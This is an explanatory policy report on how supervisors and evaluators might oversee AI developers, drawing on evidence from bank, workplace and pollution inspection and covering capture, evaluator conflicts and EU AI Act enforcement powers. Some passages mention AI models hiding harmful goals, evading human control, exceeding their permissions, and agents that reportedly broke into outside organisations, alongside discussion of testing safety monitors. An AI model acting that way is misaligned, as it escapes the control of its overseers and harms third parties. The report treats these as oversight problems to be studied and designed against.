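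The developer of a downloadable model can take it down and ask other websites to do the same, but people keep the copies they already have. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want the dangerous ability have a reason to keep the old one. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot see what somebody does on a private computer. If 10,000 people download a model and 99 per cent of them delete it when asked, 100 copies remain, and anyone who has one can make thousands more.

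In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, though Meta had meant to share them only with approved researchers. Meta sent requests to take down copies, but the weights kept circulating. Theft or a leak can thus leave a developer unable to withdraw its weights, even if it never meant to release them.

The supervisor's best chance to require a correction is before release. Afterward, fines and orders can still influence what the developer does next, and officials can warn the people the model might be used to attack. For an open-weight model, examiners would have to complete a test like Calder's before the developer published the weights. They would also have to test the model without its safeguards, since users can remove them.

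## Measured effects of supervision and inspection

A supervisor can make one firm correct one fault, but that does not prove that supervision makes firms safer in general. To test that, researchers need cases like those in the study of supervisory hours, where a firm got more or less attention for reasons unrelated to its own condition. They often compare changes over time:

estimated effect = (change at the affected firms) − (change at similar firms)

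If risky loans rise by 7 percentage points at banks that lose their supervisor and by 2 points at banks that keep theirs, the estimated effect of losing a supervisor is 5 points. This estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

### Banks with less attention, and with more

In September 1983 the regional office that supervised savings institutions, or thrifts, in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Thrifts took deposits and mostly made home loans. Of the 48 people in the office's supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they shared responsibility for almost 500 thrifts. The number of examinations, which a separate staff carried out, fell by 28 per cent, and most of the remaining ones lasted less than a day. Supervision took about two years to return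 to normal.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered thrifts in a district that lost its supervisors with thrifts in the rest of the country that had to follow the same rules. The thrifts in the district moved an extra 3.5 to 5 per cent of their assets into risky property investments, and the gap exceeded 7 percentage points by the end of 1985. They also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, but only because they used accounting devices more. Without these, their capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets. In early 1986 other districts lent the district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks, and its thrifts stopped adding risk.

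Two comparisons suggest that the Texas oil and property boom does not explain the change. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and commercial banks in the Dallas district, which had different supervisors, showed no such change. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. These figures are rougher than the others because they depend on the assumption that the extra risk led to failure as often as similar risks did elsewhere.

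The main weakness is that this was an extreme case. Supervision almost disappeared in one region soon after Congress had allowed thrifts into unfamiliar markets. A modest staff cut at a quieter time might have a much smaller effect. Still, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes a similar pattern after regulators closed individual field offices. Banks increased their borrowing relative to their capital, especially where the closure lengthened supervisors' drive to the bank.

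Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied banks that receive extra supervisory attention. Roughly the five largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get at least twice the supervisory hours of similar banks that rank lower in their own districts. Using data from 1991 to 2014, the economists matched each of these top-ranked banks with two similar banks in other districts.

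The top-ranked banks had 15 to 25 per cent fewer bad loans (loans on which borrowers had fallen far behind), and the gap was widest in downturns. Their earnings also varied about 40 per cent less. The economists estimate that 20 per cent more supervisory hours makes a bank's earnings 9 to 10 per cent less variable. That protects the bank about as much as extra capital worth 1.5 to 2 per cent of its assets.

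A bank may also be steadier simply because it is the largest in its region, for example if its depositors are more loyal. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks on local market share, among other things, but could not rule this out. They also had to leave out the very largest US banks, which have no close match in another district, and they do not know what the supervisors did with the extra hours. The closely watched banks did not receive more supervisory findings, so a count of findings would have missed the benefit. Such a count can also overstate the benefit of supervision, as with Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 open findings when it failed.

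### Stricter examiners and what they cost

Under a law passed in 1994, state and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually switching every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner treated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades. After they took over, banks increased their capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits. These changes were small, with each extra quarter of federal oversight moving the measures by 3 to 5 per cent of a standard deviation (the typical size of their swings at a single bank).

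Stricter examiners led to more bad loans, while extra hours led to fewer. This is probably because a strict examiner first makes a bank acknowledge the bad loans it already has, while years of close attention lead it to make better loans. Timing may also explain some of the increase, because banks started to adjust their books up to six months before the federal examiners were due, much as cities in Zou's pollution study prepared for monitored days.

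State regulators objected strongly to an early draft of the study. Their professional association, CSBS (2012), argued that state and federal examiners often work together and agree on ratings, and that a harsher rating is not always the right one. Cooperation would tend to make the ratings more alike, so it cannot easily explain the gap. The point about harshness is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues answer it by showing that a bank was more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had rated it more harshly than state examiners had, although they too measured serious trouble by the examiners' own ratings.

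Neither Hirtle and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues found a clear fall in loan growth under stricter supervision, though bankers often complain that it reduces lending. Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, studied banks that moved to stricter supervisors when Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen them, after the financial crisis. They found that these banks then increased their small-business lending by about 10 per cent. The increase came mostly from banks with plenty of capital, and especially from those that had changed their management practices. All these banks changed supervisors at about the same time, so the estimate could include the effects of other changes in that period.

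Supervision does cost banks money, though. In *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022) studied 91 bank holding companies before and after a 2018 law freed some large banks from certain requirements. The freed banks had lower compliance costs and higher profits afterwards, but also took more risk. The law changed the rules themselves, so the study cannot show how much of the saving came from lighter supervision.

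### Inspecting workplaces and factories

Outside banking, researchers have studied inspections that regulators assigned at random. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often require firms to keep fuller logs, which can make injuries seem to rise. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The improvement appeared to last at least five years.

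Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspections had no detectable effect on jobs or sales. However, the data are consistent with effects ranging from a 2 per cent fall in payroll to a 3 per cent rise, and from an 8.4 per cent fall in sales to an 8.8 per cent rise.

Levine also compared the study to a clinical trial, but reviewers at the US Department of Labor rated its evidence of cause and effect only "moderate". The researchers did not have the agency's list of eligible firms, so they chose the comparison firms themselves. The rating seems fair, although injuries at the inspected and comparison firms had followed similar trends before the inspections. Several older studies, none of which used random selection, had found no effect on injuries.

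*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a much weaker result from an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator more than doubled inspections at about half of the plants, chosen at random, and also had to assign the extra visits at random. According to the research centre J-PAL, each of these plants could expect about three inspections a year. Inspectors cited them for violations more than twice as often as the other plants, but the plants complied only slightly better. An earlier version of the paper reported that the regulator was also no more likely to identify extreme polluters.

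The economists' explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate comes from simulating a model of how plants and the regulator behave, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct result. The economists also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

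Inspections probably had different effects in the two places because firms had different incentives to comply. An employer that prevents injuries saves on compensation and lost working time, so an inspector may only need to point out a hazard. A factory that cleans its waste water pays for the equipment, while other people get most of the benefit. Gujarat's regulator also reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limit, so a moderate polluter had little to fear from another visit. Finally, the Californian firms had not had a recent inspection, whereas many of the Gujarat plants were already receiving inspections.

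### Choosing and paying the auditor

Gujarat also required many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year. The plants chose and paid the auditors, often at prices too low to cover the cost of taking the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants over two years. It had four parts:

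- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid a fixed fee that covered the work.
- Other technicians repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, in which plants paid their auditors directly, 29 per cent of readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit, and many of these fell just below it. The new arrangement reduced these false readings by 80 per cent. The same auditors reported more honestly at plants under the new arrangement than at plants under the old one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new arrangement then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

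The plants received all four parts together, so the effect of assigning auditors alone is unknown. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence, from outside the random comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The old system was also unusually bad, which left more room for improvement than a regulator might find elsewhere.

### Which results would carry over to AI

In most of these studies, firms behaved more safely when officials watched them more closely, though the benefit was small where officials had poor information or weak penalties. This pattern isn't specific to banks or factories, so AI developers would probably respond to supervision too, but it is much harder to predict by how much.

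The Gujarat auditor experiment offers the most direct lesson because it concerns the evaluator's incentives more than the industry. Its results support AB 1's plan for the state to assign embedded evaluators, but also suggest adding independent checks. If an evaluator reported how many planted actions Calder's monitor caught, a second team could repeat the test without warning. That team would find it harder to check a judgment such as "the risk of sabotage is very low", because it couldn't measure that risk directly. Evaluators who care about their public reputation may also have less reason to shade results than Gujarat's low-paid auditors did.

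The thrift study is relevant because AI developers, like the thrifts, keep moving into activities that nobody has much experience with. The thrifts also had a strong reason to gamble, because they had little capital of their own and a government fund insured their deposits. AI developers have no such fund, but they could take too much risk for a similar reason, since other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. The study's 7 points cannot be converted into an effect on AI.

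Results from workplace inspections would apply best to faults that an inspector can recognise and a developer can fix at modest cost, such as former employees still having access to a model's weights, or staff not repeating a test after further training. The Californian results provide little evidence on whether an inspector could find hidden goals in a model, or what the developer could do about them.

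#### Measuring rare harms

All these studies measured things that happen often, such as bad loans, injuries and emissions. The gravest AI risks are rare or have never occurred, so a similar study could not measure them directly. The number of observations needed in each group, with and without supervision, is roughly:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate of harm without supervision and *p*₂ the rate with it. The 7.84 gives researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The rates below are invented, and supervision halves each of them:

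| Outcome | Without supervision | With supervision | Observations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, per developer per year | 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| Serious incident, per developer per year | 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| Agent exceeds its permissions, per session | 0.7% | 0.35% | about 6,700 |

With ten developers, five of them supervised, researchers would need more than 900 years to detect the effect on catastrophes and about 40 years to detect the effect on serious incidents. Calder's engineers, who ran 30,000 sessions in six weeks, could produce enough sessions for the last comparison in under three weeks. But sessions by the same engineer tend to be alike, so in practice researchers would need more sessions. The result would also apply only to Calder.

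Bank researchers face a milder version of this problem. Hirtle and colleagues used earnings variability partly because failures were too rare among the banks they compared. Kandrac and Schlusche could connect risky lending to failure because about a quarter of thrifts outside the Dallas district later failed. Nobody can yet connect smaller faults in AI to catastrophes, because no catastrophes have occurred.

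A measure of frequent events can also improve while the danger grows. The thrifts' reported capital ratios rose when their supervisors left, even though the thrifts had become riskier. A supervised developer might train its agents to stop borrowing passwords without reducing the chance that they will evade human control. A model hiding a harmful goal might make fewer small mistakes than an honest one. Serious near misses are probably a better guide because they are closer to the feared event, but they are less common.

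Researchers could learn more from deployers, because there are thousands of them. A regulator could select some lenders or hospitals at random for an early examination of their AI systems and examine the rest a year later. Researchers could then compare how many loan refusals each lender had to reverse, or how often doctors had to correct the system's reading of a scan. They would have to collect these figures the same way from both groups, since examiners might prompt a firm to record more of its errors. The regulator should also keep the full list of eligible firms, which Levine and colleagues did not have.

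## Capture, leniency and misuse of supervisory power

Closer supervision usually makes firms safer, but some supervisors have overlooked serious problems for years, and others have made demands that protected nobody. Critics often blame leniency on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Tarullo finds the simple versions of this explanation unconvincing for banks and gives more weight to how supervisory agencies are organised.

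### Future employers and familiar faces

A supervisor who hopes to work for a bank may go easy on it. Tarullo doubts that this is common, since a bank has more reason to hire a rigorous examiner than a compliant one. He cites Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), who concluded that banks hire supervisors mainly for their expertise when enforcement gets tougher. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), however, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers. Patent examiners have more individual control over decisions than bank examiners do, which may explain part of the difference.

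The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period. US law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined, and Wills suggests several years for AI supervisors. Little evidence supports any particular length, and a long wait would deter recruits. With so few frontier developers, even a ban limited to companies a person had supervised could exclude them from much of the field.

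Supervisors can also come to see a firm's problems the way its managers do. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. One employee, describing colleagues who managed relationships with banks, told him that "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in".

Agencies respond by rotating staff. The NRC moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years, and Wills recommends five for AI supervisors. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a study of almost 17,000 factory audits, provides some of the better evidence for rotation. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Silicon Valley Bank's new supervisors were also more critical than the previous team, though they were applying stricter standards for large banks. Rotation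 also loses useful knowledge, because a team that has followed Marlow for three years knows which loan officer to ask.

Horizontal examinations are another check, because examiners who compare five firms are less likely to become attached to one. Hsu's account of overconfident teams before 2008 suggests that those teams needed such comparisons, but it does not show how much leniency the comparisons prevent.

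### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An independent-minded supervisor can still depend on a firm to select what it sees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It used to appoint Boeing's engineers to this role individually, and they reported to the FAA. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. An FAA office of roughly 45 people eventually oversaw about 1,500 of these engineers.

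Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that relied on a single sensor and could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The training officials agreed to leave the software out of pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, though a jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022.

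In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

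The crashes had more than one regulatory cause. The FAA lacked information before the first crash, but before the second it had an alarming estimate of the risk and still waited to act. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report also describes FAA managers overruling their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who carried out checks on the FAA's behalf reported "undue pressure".

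In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that ending delegation entirely would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress instead required the FAA to approve the employees Boeing chose, and prohibited managers from interfering with them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganised system gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, but that they could still do so through pay and layoffs. An AI supervisor short of staff would be similarly tempted to let a developer's own researchers run the official tests. If it did, it would at least need to appoint those researchers, hear from them directly and repeat some of their tests, as the examiners did with Calder's monitor.

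### Davis-Besse and the burden of proof

In 2001 workers at a nuclear plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor. The NRC asked plants at high risk of the same problem to inspect their reactors by 31 December. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but never issued it, and the agency accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

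In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems to keep the core from melting.

The compromise did not cause the corrosion, which had been going on for years, and the warnings began well before 2001. In 2000, plant staff photographed rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. Rust and boric acid had also begun to clog the filters on radiation monitors so quickly that staff changed them every other day instead of monthly. The NRC's resident inspectors knew about the filters but did not connect them with corrosion of the lid. They also had little reason to suspect the plant, which the NRC regarded as a good performer. In 2006 FirstEnergy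 admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Staff had also in effect demanded proof of a safety problem, although NRC rules allowed the agency to act when it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors made a similar mistake when they kept gathering evidence instead of acting. Officials who must prove danger before they act need information that often only the firm has.

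After the bank failures of 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a clearer procedure for escalating concerns. Tarullo suggests that such a procedure should name the officials who decide and set them a deadline. He expects it to help only a little, because it would show who had delayed without making anyone more willing to act. The NRC adopted a firmer remedy for the hazard at Davis-Besse by ordering regular inspections of reactor lids. Such a requirement works once a danger is known, but AI supervisors will often face dangers nobody has seen before.

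### Pressure from above

Tarullo thinks the least appreciated cause of leniency is the way agency leaders control their staff. Leaders cannot watch what each examiner does, so they issue priorities, which gradually become a checklist. An examiner who completes the checklist is doing what her superiors asked. If she drops an item to pursue a strange new product, her superiors may reprimand her for the gap and may reject her concern. The bank may then hear that she has lost standing at her agency and start ignoring her.

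Her choice can be written as a rough inequality. Examining something outside the checklist is in her own interest only if:

chance the bank fails × cost of being blamed > chance of a rebuff × cost of the rebuff

If an examiner sees a 1 per cent chance of failure and a 40 per cent chance of being rebuffed for raising a concern, the blame for a failure has to be 40 times as bad for her as the rebuff before it is in her interest to speak up. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this, and they generally answer that a failure is unlikely and distant while the career consequences are immediate. He acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, but it explains how an agency whose leaders want strict supervision can still miss a new kind of risk.

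A checklist can also make examiners too strict about small matters, because they may issue findings to show that they covered an item. A bank can therefore have good reason to complain that its examiners are too strict while they overlook its most serious weakness.

The Federal Reserve's programme for the eight largest US banks tries to correct this by bringing supervisors together with economists and market specialists in committees, where they can raise concerns informally. Some participants told Tarullo that the programme had become rigid, and it needs too many experts to extend to thousands of banks. He would rather have an AI model, which has no career to protect, read the agency's confidential data and flag possible problems. Supervisors would have to record what they did about each one, and their superiors would have to record any decision to overrule them. Nobody has shown that this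 would work, and supervisors might treat the model's list as a new checklist.

Politicians also press supervisors to be lenient. In 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, the business that Marlow expanded, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans. While the economy is growing, borrowers want credit and hardly anyone campaigns for stricter bank examinations. AI may differ because many people already worry about it, but customers and investors would also press a supervisor not to delay a popular model.

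### Secrecy and delayed publication

Confidentiality encourages firms to be frank with supervisors, but it also hides poor supervision. Tarullo points out that a bank can complain to senior officials or a friendly member of Congress about an unreasonable demand, while nobody outside notices a problem that examiners missed. Agency leaders can also relax supervision without changing any published rule, which he calls "stealth deregulation".

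Since 1991, the supervising agency's inspector general has had to review any bank failure that causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund. These reviews give supervisors some reason to fear being found lax, but they cover only failures, and mostly those of small banks. They also have not stopped supervisors from repeating mistakes. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve criticised its own supervision in internal reviews that it did not publish at the time, and its reports on the 2023 bank failures repeated many of the criticisms.

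An agency could instead publish a sample of old findings after several years, including findings on firms that stayed healthy. The delay would reduce the risk of frightening depositors or helping competitors. Tarullo's two general objections to greater disclosure would still apply. Published files cannot show what supervisors missed, and supervisors might put less in writing. Outside reviewers who could read the full files and reopen some examinations would address the first objection better than publication alone.

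### Arbitrary demands and a widening remit

Discretion also lets officials impose policies that no law or rule sets out. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent confidential letters asking more than twenty banks to pause cryptocurrency activities or not to begin them, though no rule prohibited them. The public saw the letters only after Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, financed a lawsuit for their release. The FDIC had grounds for concern, since Signature Bank relied heavily on cryptocurrency customers and failed in March 2023. But an open-ended request to pause lets the agency achieve much the same effect as a ban without having to defend one.

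Wills warns that an AI supervisor's remit could widen in a similar way, as politicians gave it other problems such as privacy and discrimination. These may deserve regulation, but they would compete for the time of staff hired to prevent catastrophes. Officials could also use the power to delay a model to press its developer about the model's answers to political questions. A statute could reduce this danger by listing the harms the supervisor may address and requiring it to name one of them in each finding.

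A right of appeal helps only if firms dare to use it. US bank agencies have had to offer one since 1994, but Julie Andersen Hill's *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015) found that banks seldom used it. Some may have had nothing to dispute, though a bank that expects the same examiners next year has a reason to keep quiet. People outside the supervisory team should therefore decide appeals by a short deadline, and any urgent safety limit should stay in force until they do.

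Independence from elected politicians has become harder to secure in the United States. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the law that prevented presidents from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the decision to also apply to the OCC and FDIC, though the Federal Reserve may be exempt. A new federal AI supervisor would probably answer to the president too, which might make it lenient towards the president's allies and harsh towards his critics.

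#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a government can put on a developer, although the Pentagon was acting as a customer, not a supervisor. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from defence work.

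Anthropic regards the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation as punishment for the position it took. The government argues that a supplier that can influence its models after delivery is a security risk. The courts have split so far. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court accepted the security argument and upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

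The government's concern is reasonable in principle, because an army cannot rely on a tool that its maker might restrict during an operation. But the same concern applies to some extent to any developer that controls its own models, so that concern alone is not enough to determine whether the Pentagon was reacting to a danger or to a disagreement.

Anthropic could at least challenge a public, formal decision. A supervisor who disliked a company could instead ask for endless documents or take months to review a model, which would leave a court much less to examine. Deadlines and written reasons would make this harder. Keeping the supervisor separate from departments that buy AI would also help, so that a company's refusal of a contract could not affect how it is examined.

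### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

AI evaluators have less power than government supervisors, but many depend more directly on the companies they assess. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, quoted in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Short and colleagues found that factory auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid them, which supports her concern.

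An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on that developer for resources. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Yet its investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The credits covered computing rather than salaries, but METR might have had to investigate less thoroughly without them. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, and the two models could share blind spots. A public budget for computing would let evaluators choose their own tools.

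Personal ties have also drawn criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replies that he joined after the investigation ended, which largely answers the complaint about this investigation, but the tie would matter in a future one. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Companies and safety officials point out that the field is small and that former employees know how to test the models. Evaluators could keep this expertise and still bar people from assessing a company where they or their partners recently worked or had a financial interest.

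Some METR staff are also accused of being too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long treated AI as a major danger. Such a tie might lead evaluators to exaggerate risks, whereas ties to a company might lead them to play risks down. METR's published conclusions don't clearly support either charge. It has accepted several of Anthropic's low risk estimates, but its report on four companies was more alarming. A second team with different views could repeat the tests, but METR's broader judgments would be harder to check.

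Critics of AI companies also worry that evaluation could serve the companies. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluators' incentives can lead them to side with the companies against regulation. A commenter on the essay replies that evaluators' work helped get existing regulations passed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. A company could, for instance, cite a favourable but narrow assessment whenever anyone raised a different danger.

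#### Assigning evaluators

Several proposals would make evaluators less dependent on the developers they assess. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start it. Evaluators would no longer depend on a single client, but they would still depend on the industry for funding.

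SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, requires California to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. Certification should exclude incompetent evaluators, but a developer that can choose among certified ones may still pick the most lenient.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, help fund them through industry fees and assign them to companies. The federation prefers private auditors partly because the *Slaughter* decision has weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the government would oversee the clearinghouse, so a president might influence which auditors it accredits or which companies it assigns them to.

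AB 1's plan for the state to assign embedded evaluators carries a similar risk. Officials could send hostile teams to companies they dislike and friendly teams to companies they favour. Assigning evaluators at random from a qualified list, as in the Gujarat auditor experiment, would take that choice away from both officials and developers. But the list would have to be long enough, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that evaluation is a young field. If California had six qualified teams and four had recently worked for Calder or hired its staff, conflicts of interest would leave only two to draw from.

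## What current law lets regulators do to AI developers

An evaluator's report changes little unless an official has the legal power to act on it. AI laws differ mostly in whether they let the regulator demand documents, enter premises, test models, order corrections, and punish a developer that refuses.

Suppose Calder has grown large enough for all these laws to cover it, and an employee tells officials that the company's monitor is at 61 per cent, below the company's own standard of 90. The officials' powers to respond depend on where they work.

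### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach, so this power meets Van Loo's test for supervisory access. It could ask Calder for the monitor's test results and the sessions they are based on.

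The AI Office must meet more conditions before it can test a model. Under Article 92, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then test the model only if the documents were not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from one of the most capable models.

Once the office has a reason, its access under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) can include the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise Calder could see which harmful actions the testers had planted and adjust the monitor to catch them.

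The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share staff or resources with any developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but does not choose one, which avoids the conflict of interest that arose in Gujarat when polluting plants chose their own auditors.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer make corrections, up to withdrawing or recalling a model. Although the article calls this a request, a developer that ignores it can be fined. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so it could not order Calder to improve the monitor based on the employee's report alone. If Calder offered to fix the monitor during talks, the Commission could make that commitment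 binding and close the matter.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for this as for breaking the main rules.

A developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can act sooner by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It then needs only initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

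#### Entering offices

None of these articles lets officials enter a developer's offices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, adds such a power for AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI Office inspectors may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The police can help if a company obstructs the inspectors, and the office must get a judge's approval where national law requires it.

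The inspection power covers only premises in the EU. Inspectors could visit the Paris headquarters of the developer Mistral but not a laboratory in San Francisco. The power is also for enforcing the Act's rules on AI systems, such as its bans and its duties for high-risk uses, so officials could not use it simply to see how Calder tests a model.

For these systems, the office can also charge a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company complies. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover would pay up to about €2.7 million a day.

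### How the EU has used its powers

By August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office had spent a year in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The Commission still calls these dialogues its first choice, with formal powers in reserve. Bank supervisors use informal advice in much the same way.

The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers four kinds of question:

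- How do they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model?
- How much access do they give outside evaluators?
- What do they do with outsiders' safety recommendations?
- How do they monitor a model's use after release?

More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. A company that does not answer a request can expect a second request, and then a fine.

These requests resemble a horizontal examination, except that nobody has to check the answers against what employees do.

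*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations over the summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered, among other subjects, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

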